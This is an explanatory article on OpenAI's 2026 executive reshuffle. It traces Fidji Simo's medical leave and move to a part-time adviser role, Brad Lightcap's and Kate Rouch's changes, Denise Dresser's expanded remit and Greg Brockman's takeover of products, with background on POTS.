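# The OpenAI executive reshuffle of April 2026

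## Who ran what at OpenAI before April 2026?

In April 2026 OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, reshuffled its senior management. On 3 April Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products and business, told staff in a memo that she was taking medical leave, that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, was moving to a new role, and that Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, was stepping down. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, took over products, and three other executives split the business side, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). By mid-August Simo had given up her full-time post, Lightcap had announced that he was leaving, and OpenAI was replacing Denise Dresser, the sales chief who had taken over most of Lightcap's work.

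OpenAI started as a research laboratory. It says it aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual tasks, and to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. ChatGPT made it a consumer company as well, with nearly 1 billion users by April 2026, according to a spokesperson cited in *OpenAI's AGI boss is taking a leave of absence* (Field, 2026). It sells ChatGPT subscriptions, AI services for businesses, and Codex, a coding agent (a program that writes and changes software on instruction).

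OpenAI also spends far more than it earns. Deutsche Bank expected it to lose $143 billion between 2024 and 2029. An OpenAI spokesperson called that figure incorrect, and a person familiar with the numbers said the company's own projections were in line with reports that it would burn through $111 billion in cash by 2030. Daring Fireball's *Business Insider Profiles Fidji Simo, OpenAI's 'CEO of Applications'* (2026) quotes both figures from the profile. With a stock market listing in prospect, OpenAI needed its products to make money, and this became Simo's job in August 2025.

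### How OpenAI came to have two chief executives

Before Simo, Lightcap ran the business side. He had worked with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at the venture capital firm Y Combinator. In 2018 he joined what he called a "sleepy nonprofit" as its chief financial officer (CFO), and he became COO four years later, according to Fortune's *What an expanded mandate means for OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap* (2025). During those years he worked on finance, legal affairs, corporate security, government relations and partnerships, according to Open Magazine's *Meet Brad Lightcap* (2026).

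On 24 March 2025 Altman expanded Lightcap's role as chief operating officer. OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) put Lightcap in charge of the business and its day-to-day operations, including strategy, partnerships and infrastructure. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI expands COO's role as Altman focuses on research and products* (2025) reported that his new duties included expansion abroad and dealings with Microsoft and Apple. Altman planned to spend more time on research and products. The next day, Fortune asked whether Lightcap might become OpenAI's next chief executive.

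Six weeks later, on 7 May, Altman told staff that Simo would join as "CEO of Applications", a new post reporting to him. His message, published by OpenAI (2025), described Applications as a group of existing business and operational teams. Simo's division therefore took in much of what Altman had just handed to Lightcap. Altman wrote that a leak had forced him to announce the appointment early. The idea behind it was not sudden, however. In *OpenAI Hires Instacart CEO Simo For Major Leadership Role*, Lessin and Efrati cite two people who had spoken to Altman as saying that in recent months he had expressed a lack of interest in running the entire company.

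Simo was one of three directors who joined OpenAI's board in March 2024, after Altman's return as chief executive, according to The Star's *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026). An earlier board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. Simo had spent a decade at Meta, where she built Facebook's advertising business and ran the Facebook app from 2019 to 2021. She then led the grocery delivery company Instacart through its initial public offering (IPO) in 2023.

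Altman wrote, "I remain the CEO of OpenAI", and kept direct charge of research, safety and compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. His March 2025 plan had also kept products under him, but by February 2026 Simo oversaw ChatGPT, the video app Sora, Codex, advertising and the enterprise business (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*). The main difference between Lightcap's enlarged job and Simo's was that she ran the products as well as the business.

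Simo began work in August 2025. Altman said that month that he wanted her because he could not run four companies, which he listed as a consumer technology company, an infrastructure project, a research laboratory and a collection of newer bets such as robots and devices. He added, "It's an open question if I can run one," according to TechYes' *The power shift inside OpenAI*, a copy of a newsletter from the technology site The Verge. Simo likewise told Schiffer, in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Plans to Make ChatGPT Way More Useful*, that Altman wanted to focus on research and compute and that she was trying to free up his time.

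Commentators disagreed about how much power the second CEO title gave Simo. Siegler, in *OpenAI's Odyssey*, took it as a hint that she would be chief executive in all but name. Daring Fireball, a technology blog, was suspicious of any company with two CEOs and did not think Simo looked like Altman's equal. The record fits Daring Fireball's view better. Simo ran a very large part of the company, but as Altman's deputy. In his May 2025 message, Altman kept oversight of every part of the company, including Simo's, and promised to "stay closely involved with key company decisions".

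### Brockman, Rouch and Dresser

Brockman, OpenAI's president, worked on Altman's side of the company. Fortune (2024) reported in August of that year that he had recently taken an extended leave of absence. By August 2025 he was overseeing what OpenAI calls scaling, which means building enough computing capacity for ever larger models and their users. The best-known part of this work is Stargate, the company's data-centre programme. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), Brockman later told reporters that in 2025 he had been "very focused" on computing and on "the model execution side". In March 2026 he also took charge of the company's security team. He therefore knew the infrastructure under the products well, but Simo ran the products.

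Rouch, who had run marketing at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, became CMO in December 2024, before Simo arrived. She was diagnosed with breast cancer shortly before she started the job. Simo later credited her with building a marketing team "in record time" and putting OpenAI's products in front of the Super Bowl audience.

Dresser was the newcomer, having joined in December 2025 as chief revenue officer (CRO), the executive in charge of sales. She had been chief executive of Slack, the workplace messaging company owned by the software firm Salesforce, where she had earlier held several senior posts. Simo's experience was in consumer apps and advertising, while Dresser had spent decades selling software to companies, the customers OpenAI would soon decide to prioritize.

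### The size of Simo's job

When Simo started, OpenAI had roughly 3,000 employees, and The Verge expected her to oversee most of them. Business Insider put her share at nearly two-thirds of the company in March 2026, and Hinchliffe (2026), in *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI*, put it at more than half of the workforce. Her Cannes Lions speaker biography, *Fidji Simo*, lists product development, engineering, sales, finance, marketing, legal and people teams. According to Fortune (2025), she managed everything except research and computing, which were Altman's.

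Advertising was the part of Simo's job closest to her old work. She told Heath that advertisements in ChatGPT would be more like Google's, which respond to what a person is searching for, than like the Facebook system she had helped to build. The AI model would have no information about an advertisement on the screen unless the user asked about it, and would then give a neutral assessment, even if it was unflattering. She expected advertising to remain a minority of revenue "probably forever". In late March 2026 OpenAI was still testing advertisements in the free and cheap versions of ChatGPT.

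In January 2026 Simo's division introduced ChatGPT Health, which connects to a user's medical records and wellness apps and offers a more secure setting for medical questions. Hinchliffe thinks Simo's own chronic illness influenced the decision to prioritize it.

In December 2025 OpenAI declared a "Code Red", an internal push to speed up ChatGPT's growth under pressure from Google and Anthropic, its main rival in AI for businesses. Simo told Heath that it affected the ChatGPT and product research teams but not the long-term research groups under Altman. The split between the two halves of the company thus went beyond titles, since one half could be in a crisis while the other carried on.

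By March 2026 the division's main project was the super app, a planned desktop application combining ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's web browser, Atlas. Simo led the early work on it.

### Side quests, Sora and a talk show

Alongside the super app, OpenAI decided to do fewer things. In mid-March 2026 Simo told staff, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." The company's priorities were now coding tools and business customers, a market in which it had fallen behind Anthropic.

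The date of the talk is unclear. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), published on 25 March and citing CNBC, places it in the previous week, but TBPN Digest's *OpenAI pivots to enterprise and coding, declares war on side quests* (2026) had already placed it a week before that. Simo may have given the message more than once.

It is also unclear who chose what to cut. The Wall Street Journal later credited Simo with cutting side projects such as Sora, in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Shocking No One, Fidji Simo, Would-Be Usurper, Is Out at OpenAI* (2026). According to TBPN Digest, which is only a summary of a talk show, Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, picked the projects to wind down. Altman told staff about Sora's end himself, on 24 March. I can only guess how the decision was made, but the two accounts are compatible. Simo could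 set the priorities for her division, while moving computing power from one use to another needed Altman, who controlled it.

Sora was the most visible product OpenAI cut. The app launched in September 2025 and went viral, but the company gave it up six months later. The Information reported that employees had complained that Sora drained computing resources. Industry estimates quoted by Parekh in *AI* put its running costs at roughly $15 million a day, against about $2.1 million in purchases over its lifetime. If those estimates are roughly right, Sora's lifetime revenue covered less than four hours of its costs. OpenAI also shelved its plan to put video generation into ChatGPT. Walt Disney, which had agreed to license its characters to Sora and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, dropped the investment.

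On 2 April, Simo announced the purchase of TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a talk show that airs live for three hours every weekday and has a large following in the technology industry. In her message to staff, which OpenAI (2026) published, she argued that the standard approach to communications did not suit the company. She promised the hosts editorial independence and said she also wanted their marketing talent for work outside the show. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026) called the purchase unusual, since OpenAI had mostly bought companies to recruit AI specialists. Neither side disclosed the terms.

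### A new title and the reporting lines

In his memo of 24 March, which also ended Sora, Altman gave up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on supply chains, data centres and raising capital. The safety team went to Chen's research organisation and the security team to Brockman. Altman also renamed Simo's organisation "AGI Deployment", and her title changed from CEO of Applications to CEO of AGI Deployment. Bloomberg still used the old name on 2 April.

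The Star links Simo's new title to OpenAI's focus on AGI research and a single super app, while Fortune's *Fidji Simo* says it reflects the expansive nature of her role. The first explanation is more convincing, because her role was already that expansive in February, under the old title. The new title came with a change of strategy, and there is no sign that it brought her new duties.

The table shows roughly who reported to whom just before the April memo. Altman's side is based on The Verge's August 2025 list of expected direct reports and the changes of 24 March. On Simo's side, Hinchliffe confirms the reporting line for the CFO, Sarah Friar, and Simo described Lightcap's and Rouch's moves as changes within AGI Deployment. Simo also wrote that Dresser would now report directly to her, which implies that Dresser had previously reported to her through someone else, most likely Lightcap.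 The line for Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer (CSO), is inferred from The Verge's expectation that the policy and legal leaders would report to Simo.

| Executive | Job on 2 April 2026 | Reported to |
|---|---|---|
| Fidji Simo | CEO of AGI Deployment: products and business | Altman |
| Greg Brockman | President: scaling, data centres, security | Altman |
| Mark Chen | Chief research officer: research, safety | Altman |
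| Brad Lightcap | COO: business operations, government work | Simo |
| Sarah Friar | CFO: finance | Simo |
| Kate Rouch | CMO: marketing | Simo (probably) |
| Jason Kwon | CSO: strategy, including TBPN | Simo (probably) |
| Denise Dresser | CRO: sales | Lightcap (probably) |

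## What did the memo of 3 April 2026 change?

Simo sent her memo on a Friday, while OpenAI's staff were on a break and the day after she announced the purchase of TBPN. She gave what she called three updates on AGI Deployment, the first about Lightcap, the second about Rouch and the last about her own leave.

The news became public the same day. The Information reported on the memo first, as Axios acknowledged, and reporters at Axios, Bloomberg and The Verge then saw it themselves. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) appeared at 7:15 p.m. UTC (12:15 p.m. in San Francisco). Field published the memo's full text at The Verge.

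OpenAI had published Simo's message about TBPN on its website a day earlier, but this memo reached the public through reporters. *Fidji Simo's medical leave from OpenAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026) quotes a post in which Simo wrote of "having my health issues exposed to the world". However, Axios updated its story to make clear that she had been open about the diagnosis since before she joined OpenAI.

The first reports disagree on several points, including how much of Lightcap's job went to Dresser and whether Rouch was leaving or going on leave. The memo's full text settles most of them.

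### Lightcap and Dresser

Simo wrote that Lightcap had "decided to transition into a new role focused on special projects", reporting to Altman. The only project she named was DeployCo, a planned company that would put OpenAI's engineers to work inside client businesses. She called Lightcap "our go-to for complex deals and investments across the company". The only reason she gave for the change was that it would let him concentrate on this work, which was already part of his job as COO.

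The memo probably changed Lightcap's formal reporting line from Simo to Altman. Simo announced his move as a change within her own organisation and listed "reporting to Sam" as part of the new role. *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role* (Kahn, 2025) had also described her division as including all of OpenAI's business operations, which were the COO's job. However, when Lightcap announced his departure in August, Fortune (2026) wrote that in his special projects role he "still reported to CEO Sam Altman", which suggests that he had reported to Altman all along. By the time of the memo, Lightcap had worked with Altman for about ten years, and the formal line may not have mattered much to either of them.

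Dresser was to "take over Brad's scope", except for government work and OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of partnerships with national governments. Those two areas went to the strategy organisation under Kwon.

Dresser seems to have received most of Lightcap's duties, though accounts differ. Telecomlive's *Big shakeup at OpenAI*, which repeats Bloomberg's story, says "some of Lightcap's duties". Field wrote "much" of his work, while Axios wrote "most" and added that Dresser would remain chief revenue officer. Simo's own wording is broader, giving Dresser everything apart from the two exceptions. Taken literally, that is too broad, because Lightcap kept the complex deals.

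It was a large promotion in any case. OpenAI (2025) had hired Dresser less than four months earlier to oversee "global revenue strategy across enterprise and customer success", and Simo now wanted her to lead "all of our commercial teams". The COO's job had been even broader when OpenAI expanded it in March 2025, but some of those duties had surely moved elsewhere by April 2026. For example, the 2025 plan made Lightcap responsible for infrastructure, but Brockman was now overseeing the data centres. Simo did not list the duties Lightcap still had, so it is hard to say exactly what Dresser inherited.

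Dresser also began reporting to Simo, who wrote, "Denise will report directly to me." Outlook Business' *OpenAI Restructures Top Team Ahead Of IPO, CMO To Step Down* said Dresser would "continue reporting to Simo", but "continue" is almost certainly a mistake, because TechRepublic's *OpenAI Poaches Slack CEO for Revenue Chief Role* reported when OpenAI hired her that she would report to Lightcap. Lightcap's move removed the layer of management between Simo and the head of sales.

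### Rouch and Briggs

Simo's second update was that Rouch had "decided to step down as CMO to focus on her cancer recovery". Rouch gave the same reason on LinkedIn, in a post quoted by EVENTFAQS's *Kate Rouch Steps Down as CMO of OpenAI* (2026): "I'm stepping down from my role to focus on recovery."

Other outlets described the move differently. Bloomberg counted Rouch as one of two executives "going on leave". QOSHE's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as 2 executives take medical leave*, a copy of a report by the business site Quartz, also said she was taking leave. Bizcommunity's *OpenAI's CMO resigns for health reasons* said she had resigned.

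The confusion probably comes from the memo itself. Simo wrote that Rouch was stepping down, and a few lines later said that Rouch would help find a successor "while she's on leave". Rouch both gave up the post of CMO and went on leave from the company. It is therefore misleading to say only that she went on leave, which suggests that OpenAI was keeping her old job open, or that she resigned, which suggests that she had left OpenAI altogether.

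Simo wrote that Rouch planned to return in a "different, more narrowly scoped role" once she was well enough. Rouch was more cautious in her own post, writing that she hoped to return, according to Axios and EVENTFAQS.

Gary Briggs, a former CMO of Meta, was to run marketing until OpenAI hired a permanent CMO. According to Axios, he had filled in for Rouch during an earlier absence. He would report to Kwon, and the two would lead the search.

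Kwon's strategy organisation, which already included TBPN, gained marketing and government work. This gave him responsibility for much of OpenAI's dealings with the outside world. Hannah Wong, the chief communications officer, had left in January, according to Field, so by early April OpenAI had lost its heads of both communications and marketing. Simo did not say whether the next CMO would report to Kwon or to her.

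### Simo's leave

Simo wrote in her third update that she had to take medical leave "for the next several weeks" because of a "neuroimmune condition", which she did not name in the memo. Axios identified it as postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), in which standing up makes the heart race. The Decoder's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as health issues force key executives to step back* called it an autoimmune disease, a more specific claim than Simo's.

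Outlook Business described the leave as "extended". Simo gave no return date, but "several weeks" is a fairly short absence, and she told staff that she could not wait to be back "soon". "Extended" proved more accurate, though nobody could have known that from the memo. Fortune (2026) reported that Simo announced in July that she would not return full-time.

Simo divided her work among four colleagues. She wrote that "Greg [Brockman] will handle product" and that Kwon, Friar and Dresser would "hold down the fort" on the business side. Field reported that Brockman's part included the super app, the main project of Simo's division, which the memo did not mention.

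She did not explain how the other three would split the business side, so Axios and Hinchliffe could report only that they would share it. Four months later, Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) said Dresser had been assigned to fill in for both Lightcap and Simo. Dresser did take over Lightcap's operations almost alone, but the article overstates her part in covering for Simo, at least under the plan of 3 April.

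### Who held each duty before and after

Simo did not call any of the moves permanent, but she gave an end point for only two. The cover for her own job would last until she returned, and Briggs would run marketing until OpenAI found a new CMO. The table treats the other changes as lasting.

| Duty | Before the memo | After the memo | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, including the super app | Simo | Brockman | During Simo's leave |
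| Overall charge of the business side | Simo | Kwon, Friar and Dresser together | During Simo's leave |
| Business operations | Lightcap | Dresser | Lasting |
| Sales | Dresser, under Lightcap | Dresser, under Simo | Lasting |
| Government work and OpenAI for Countries | Lightcap | Kwon | Lasting |
| Complex deals and investments, including DeployCo | Lightcap, as COO | Lightcap, under Altman | Lasting |
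| Marketing | Rouch | Briggs, under Kwon | Until OpenAI hired a new CMO |
| Finance | Friar | Friar | No change |
| The title of COO | Lightcap | Nobody | Not stated |

Simo was the only one of the three who expected to return to the same job. Lightcap had a new one, and Rouch hoped to take a smaller one later. Describing the whole reshuffle as temporary cover for a medical leave is therefore a little misleading. If Simo had come back in May, Brockman would presumably have handed products back to her, but OpenAI would still have had a different person running operations and a vacancy in marketing.

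### Gaps in the plan

Simo did not name a new chief operating officer or say whether OpenAI would look for one. Dresser took over most of the COO's work but kept her old title.

Simo announced in the memo that Dresser would report directly to her, but also that she herself was going away. Friar also reported to Simo, and Kwon probably did, so all three of the people who were to look after the business side would have an absent boss. Simo appointed no acting head of AGI Deployment.

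The innocent explanation is that Simo was probably describing how her division would work once she was back, since companies do not usually redraw their reporting lines for an absence of a few weeks. That is sensible for a short leave, but the longer she was away, the more someone else would have to supervise these executives.

After the memo, Altman was most likely the person who would settle disputes between products and business, such as how far to push advertising in ChatGPT. Simo could settle them herself because she had been in charge of both. With Brockman running products and three other people running the business, Altman was the only executive above all four. He had hired Simo partly so that he could spend his time on research and computing power. In the memo, Simo mentioned him only as Lightcap's new boss.

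He already faced at least one difficult question. In her newsletter of 6 April, Hinchliffe cited a report by The Information that Altman and Friar disagreed about when OpenAI should go public. Altman wanted to do it in 2026, while Friar had concerns about whether the organisation was ready. Friar's usual boss was now on leave, and Friar had just taken on part of the boss's work.

OpenAI's public response did not address any of this. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, told The Verge that the company had "a strong leadership team focused on our biggest priorities", which she listed as frontier research, user growth and business use of AI. She said OpenAI was "well-positioned to keep executing with continuity and momentum". Simo had similarly told staff that the company was "in great hands".

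Investors had reason to want that assurance. OpenAI had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Outlook Business, and Bloomberg noted that the company might go public before the end of the year.

The promise of continuity had some basis. The four people covering for Simo already held senior posts at OpenAI, Briggs had run its marketing before, and Simo told staff that the product strategy was already in place. Hinchliffe was not entirely reassured, because she thought the long list of stand-ins showed how important Simo was to the business. The cover was also thinner than it looked, because Dresser was starting most of Lightcap's job while helping to cover Simo's.

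## Why did Simo and Rouch step back, and what happened to them?

Simo and Rouch had both been ill for almost their whole time at OpenAI. Simo's chronic condition flared up a few weeks before she started, and Rouch learned she had breast cancer a few weeks into her job. Both worked through their illness for months before deciding they could not continue. By December 2026 neither had returned to her old job.

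### Simo's illness before April 2026

Simo wrote in July 2026 that she had lived with her illness for seven years, so it began in about 2019, the year she took over the Facebook app. eNCA's *OpenAI number two Simo steps down to focus on health* (2026) gives the same year. Stanciuc's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (2026) dates the diagnosis itself to 2019, which may be a little early, because Simo has described a three-year search for one.

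Two years after Simo fell ill, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered her a year off. "I immediately said no," she wrote, in a passage quoted in Hiru News' *Fidji Simo steps down from full time role at OpenAI*. By her own dates, the offer came in about 2021, the year she left Facebook to run Instacart, her first job as a chief executive.

Simo relapsed a few weeks before she started at OpenAI in August 2025, according to *Fidji Simo's medical leave from OpenAI puts a spotlight* (Hinchliffe, 2026). OpenAI had announced her appointment in May, so she had accepted the job before the relapse. In her April 2026 memo, she told staff that she had since postponed medical tests and new therapies to "not miss a single day of work".

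She first took time off for tests in the second half of March, two weeks before the staff break. After the tests she concluded that she had "pushed a little too far" and needed to try new treatments to stabilise her health.

### What POTS is

POTS is a disorder of the autonomic nervous system, the nerves that control heartbeat, blood pressure and other involuntary functions. When a person stands up, gravity pulls half a litre or more of blood into the legs and abdomen. Normally the nerves tighten the blood vessels and the heart speeds up by perhaps 10 to 20 beats a minute. In people with POTS, the heart speeds up much more and does not settle.

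Doctors diagnose POTS in adults when the heart rate rises by at least 30 beats a minute within ten minutes of standing and stays up, without a marked fall in blood pressure. For teenagers the threshold is 40 beats. The patient must also have had symptoms, usually for at least three months, and doctors have to rule out other causes of a fast pulse, such as dehydration or anaemia.

Suppose a woman has a heart rate of 70 beats a minute and a blood pressure of 118/76 while lying down. After she has stood for five minutes her heart rate is 108, after ten minutes it is 106, and her blood pressure has hardly changed. She meets the rule because her heart rate rose by more than 30 beats a minute and stayed there. If it had settled at 90, the rise of 20 would have been too small. If the first blood pressure figure had dropped from 118 to 90, doctors would instead suspect orthostatic hypotension, in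 which blood pressure falls on standing and the heart speeds up to compensate.

The usual symptoms are light-headedness, palpitations, trembling, exhaustion and difficulty concentrating, which patients often call "brain fog". Some people faint. Lying down usually brings relief. Severity varies widely. Stanciuc notes that many people can manage the condition, but that flares can be debilitating.

Treatment mostly aims to control the symptoms. Doctors commonly recommend more fluid and salt, compression garments, and an exercise programme that starts with seated or reclining activities, such as rowing. They may add drugs that slow the heart, tighten the blood vessels or help the body hold on to fluid. These measures help many patients, but no treatment works reliably for everyone, and much of the evidence comes from small trials. Some people recover, others improve but keep some symptoms, and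 others stay ill for years. Studies of recovery have followed different groups of patients, so they give only a rough idea of how common each outcome is.

The Decoder called POTS an autoimmune disease, one in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. Hinchliffe did too in July, although in April she had used Simo's word, "neuroimmune". "Autoimmune" is too definite. Some people with POTS have antibodies against their own tissue, and the condition often begins after an infection, so the immune system may well be involved in some cases. But nobody has shown that an autoimmune reaction causes POTS in general, and doctors diagnose it from heart rate and symptoms, not from an antibody test. "Neuroimmune" is looser, since it implies only that the nervous and immune systems both play a part, but even that goes somewhat beyond what doctors have established for every patient.

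### From "several weeks" to a part-time role

Simo told staff on 3 April that she would be away for several weeks. On 9 July, she announced that she would become a part-time adviser instead of returning to her full-time job. She told employees in a note, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in People Matters' *OpenAI's No. 2 executive Fidji Simo steps down from full-time role*, and posted a long statement on X the same day.

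In a passage of her statement quoted by The Star, Simo described a "severe exacerbation" of her illness. During her leave she had realised that recovery would be "much longer and more complex than I had anticipated" and would need her full attention. She did not blame OpenAI. *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness* (Ray, 2026) quotes her as writing that many people had called her courageous for going on leave. But she wrote that she was making the decision only now "because I failed to make it many times before". She also wrote that she had repeatedly ignored advice to slow down over the years, and said of Zuckerberg's offer, "I wish I had listened."

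She also said stopping had been so hard because her job at OpenAI had felt like "a role that my entire career had been building toward", according to eNCA. Altman replied on X that he was "really sad about this" and grateful for her work and friendship.

Stanciuc wrote that the leave had "become an exit". Simo left management but did not leave the company altogether. Hinchliffe (2026) reported in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* that she was still working as an adviser in mid-August.

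### Who took over Simo's duties

OpenAI split Simo's job among three people already at the company. Hinchliffe reported in July that much of it was going to Brockman and Kwon, and that Friar, who was busy preparing for the IPO, would take on some of the rest. Brockman had run products since April, so the announcement made his temporary role permanent. Hinchliffe does not say which duties went to Kwon and which to Friar.

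The list matches the one in Simo's April memo, except that it omits Dresser, who was still chief revenue officer in July. Five weeks later, news broke of her departure. Dresser already had most of Lightcap's work, so OpenAI may have left her off the list because she had enough to do, and the omission was not necessarily an early sign that she would leave.

OpenAI seems to have abolished Simo's post in practice, whether or not it formally decided to. People Matters wrote that her decision left Altman "searching for a successor", but this is doubtful. A company looking for a new head of products and business does not usually divide the job among three executives, except as a stopgap. By mid-August, Hinchliffe was describing the division as something that had already happened, and she mentioned no search.

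### Rouch's diagnosis and two absences

Hinchliffe wrote that Rouch learned of her cancer shortly before she took the job in December 2024, but Rouch herself gave a slightly later date. In June 2025 she wrote on LinkedIn that she was diagnosed with invasive breast cancer "just weeks into my dream job" (Wiggers, 2025, *OpenAI's marketing head takes leave to undergo breast cancer treatment*). She added that she had been in chemotherapy for five months, which would mean it began around January 2025.

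In her April 2026 post, Rouch wrote more vaguely that she had been diagnosed a year and a half earlier, "just as I stepped into the CMO role". Her 2025 version is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and she wrote it much closer to the event. The difference matters a little, because in Hinchliffe's version Rouch took the job knowing she had cancer, while in Rouch's own version she found out after she had started.

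For those first five months, she led the marketing team while undergoing chemotherapy. In June 2025 she took three months' leave for further treatment, and Briggs ran marketing in her place. She then returned as CMO until April 2026.

AdTech Today's *Kate Rouch Steps Down As OpenAI Chief Marketing Officer* (2026) quotes her April statement at length. She described the cancer as "late-stage" and wrote that leading the team during intense treatment was "the hardest thing I've ever done". She had carried on because she loved the job and the team. "You can't outwork your body," she wrote, and of her limits she said, "I've reached mine." She also thanked Briggs for "stepping in (again)", as quoted in Business Chief's *Why is OpenAI Reshuffling its C-suite?*

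There appears to be no report that Rouch had returned by December 2026 in the smaller role she hoped for, and neither she nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly that she had given up the idea.

### Two CMO roles in place of one

OpenAI filled part of Rouch's job within eight weeks. In May 2026 it hired Colin Fleming, CMO of the business software company ServiceNow, as CMO of its business unit. *OpenAI hires ServiceNow CMO Colin Fleming to lead business-unit marketing* (Drecksler, 2026), which summarises a report by the trade magazine Adweek, describes him as Rouch's successor. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) counts him among the five big hires behind OpenAI's push to sell to large companies.

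Fleming only partly replaced Rouch, since Rouch had run marketing for the whole company and Fleming's title covered just the business unit. Briggs and Kwon had set out in April to find a permanent CMO, but OpenAI ended up dividing the job, as in Ad Age's headline, *A maturing OpenAI splits marketing duties between two CMO roles*. Only Fleming is clearly identified as holding one of the two roles. In July OpenAI appointed Mili Kapoor, who had led iPad product marketing at Apple, but Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI appoints former Apple iPad marketing lead Mili Kapoor*, gives her title as consumer marketing lead, not CMO.

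The reporting line changed too. Briggs had reported to Kwon, the strategy chief, but Fleming was to report to Dresser, the head of sales. Before ServiceNow, Fleming had spent 13 years at Salesforce, Dresser's former employer, so the two probably knew each other. Putting business marketing under sales made sense at the time, because OpenAI needed to win over companies. According to figures from the expense platform Ramp, which Drecksler cites, 34.4% of businesses were using Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% were using OpenAI, whose share had slipped. Fleming had spent some 15 years marketing software to businesses. But less than three months after his appointment became public, Dresser was leaving.

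### Simo's work on neuroimmune disease

Simo had been working on illnesses like her own for years before her leave. In 2021 she co-founded the Metrodora Institute to bring together the different kinds of specialist care that people with neuroimmune disorders, especially women, need. Its clinic, which also supported research, opened in Salt Lake City in April 2023. It closed in July 2025, within a few weeks of both Simo's relapse and her first day at OpenAI.

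Metrodora's nonprofit arm survives as the Complex Disorders Alliance, which supports research into neuroimmune disease. Simo is its president. In 2025 she also co-founded ChronicleBio, which collects biological samples and health data from people with POTS, long Covid and ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome). The company aims to find biomarkers, measurable signs in the body that could help doctors diagnose these conditions and researchers develop treatments.

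While on leave, she wrote on X that any good that came of the publicity about her health would be greater awareness of such conditions. Hinchliffe quotes her as having "high hopes" that AI would speed up the search for cures, "but patients cannot wait".

Little is on record about what Simo has done since July. She said she would still contribute to OpenAI as an adviser, and eNCA reported that she was still deeply interested in what AI could do for healthcare. There is no sign that she has taken another full-time job. Her patient organisations all predate her resignation, so she does not appear to have left OpenAI to run them.

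### Fortune's argument about women and illness

In three columns, Hinchliffe, who edits Fortune's coverage of powerful women, drew a wider lesson from the two cases. In April she wrote that Simo and Rouch were both sharing more about their health than was required or typical, and that this is "something we often see from female execs".

Rouch is a fair example, since she announced her diagnosis herself in 2025, when she could have taken leave without giving a reason. Simo is a weaker one because her condition was already public, so by 2026 she had little left to disclose. She also ran most of the company and had to explain her sudden absence to thousands of employees. Her complaint about the exposure suggests that she did not welcome all of the attention. Hinchliffe also offers no comparison with men, some of whom have been equally open. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, told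 employees and shareholders in 2014 that he had throat cancer.

Hinchliffe goes further in her July column, arguing that Simo's resignation shows how fragile women's hold on power is. Part of her argument is about numbers. Jane Stevenson of the recruitment firm Korn Ferry had told her, when discussing a woman's departure from the race to succeed Dimon, that such things happen to men every day but matter more when few women are in the running. This is plausible, and it could be true even if OpenAI treated no one badly.

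Hinchliffe also suggests that women are reluctant to step away from top jobs because so few women get them, while a man might be more confident that his job will be waiting for him. OpenAI's history only partly supports this. Brockman came back as president after an extended leave in 2024, but he is a co-founder, and Rouch also got her job back after her leave in 2025. Simo wrote that she had grown up believing that opportunities were "precious", but she connected this with her childhood in a fishing family in the south of France, and ambitious men from similar backgrounds might say the same.

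The July column ends by claiming that in a world built to keep women in power, Simo "would have had the support to stay there". If "support" means help from an employer or the people around her, this conflicts with Simo's statement in April that she could not avoid a medical leave despite "all the resources at my disposal and an incredible support system". Her statement fits much better with another point in the column, which Hinchliffe takes from the philanthropist Melinda French Gates, that poor research and treatment for women's health problems keep women from power. Most people with POTS are women, and Simo said she lacked a better treatment.

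In August, when Dresser was leaving too, Hinchliffe wrote that of four senior women OpenAI had hired in about two years, only Friar was still in her original role. She added that men had left as well and that illness was outside the company's control. She also wrote that men had replaced all the women who left. This is not quite right for Simo, since by Hinchliffe's own account some of Simo's duties went to Friar.

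## What did Brockman do with the product organisation?

In April 2026 Brockman was managing OpenAI's products until Simo came back. By late August he was running the products, the data centres and most of the commercial side, and in December he told staff how to choose their projects. His role grew mostly when other executives left or went on leave. During this period he merged ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's developer tools into one effort, and OpenAI released a new ChatGPT built on Codex.

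### From stand-in to head of product

In her April memo, Simo gave Brockman her product teams, in addition to the computing and security work he already had. On 15 May, Brockman announced a reorganisation that made him "the official lead of all things product", according to The Verge's *OpenAI keeps shuffling its executives in bid to win AI agent battle* (2026).

Simo was still on leave when OpenAI announced the reorganisation, and she had handed over products only until her return. OpenAI said she had worked with Brockman on the changes, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts Greg Brockman in Charge of Product*, and nothing she has said publicly contradicts this, though the timing could make the announcement look like a takeover. Even so, if she had come back in June, she would have found new groups with new heads, and taking products back would have been much harder than it looked in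 April.

When Simo announced on 9 July that she would not return full-time, Brockman kept the products. CNBC called him the "new second-in-command at OpenAI" and reported that the company did not plan to replace her, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026), so the split of her job was meant to last.

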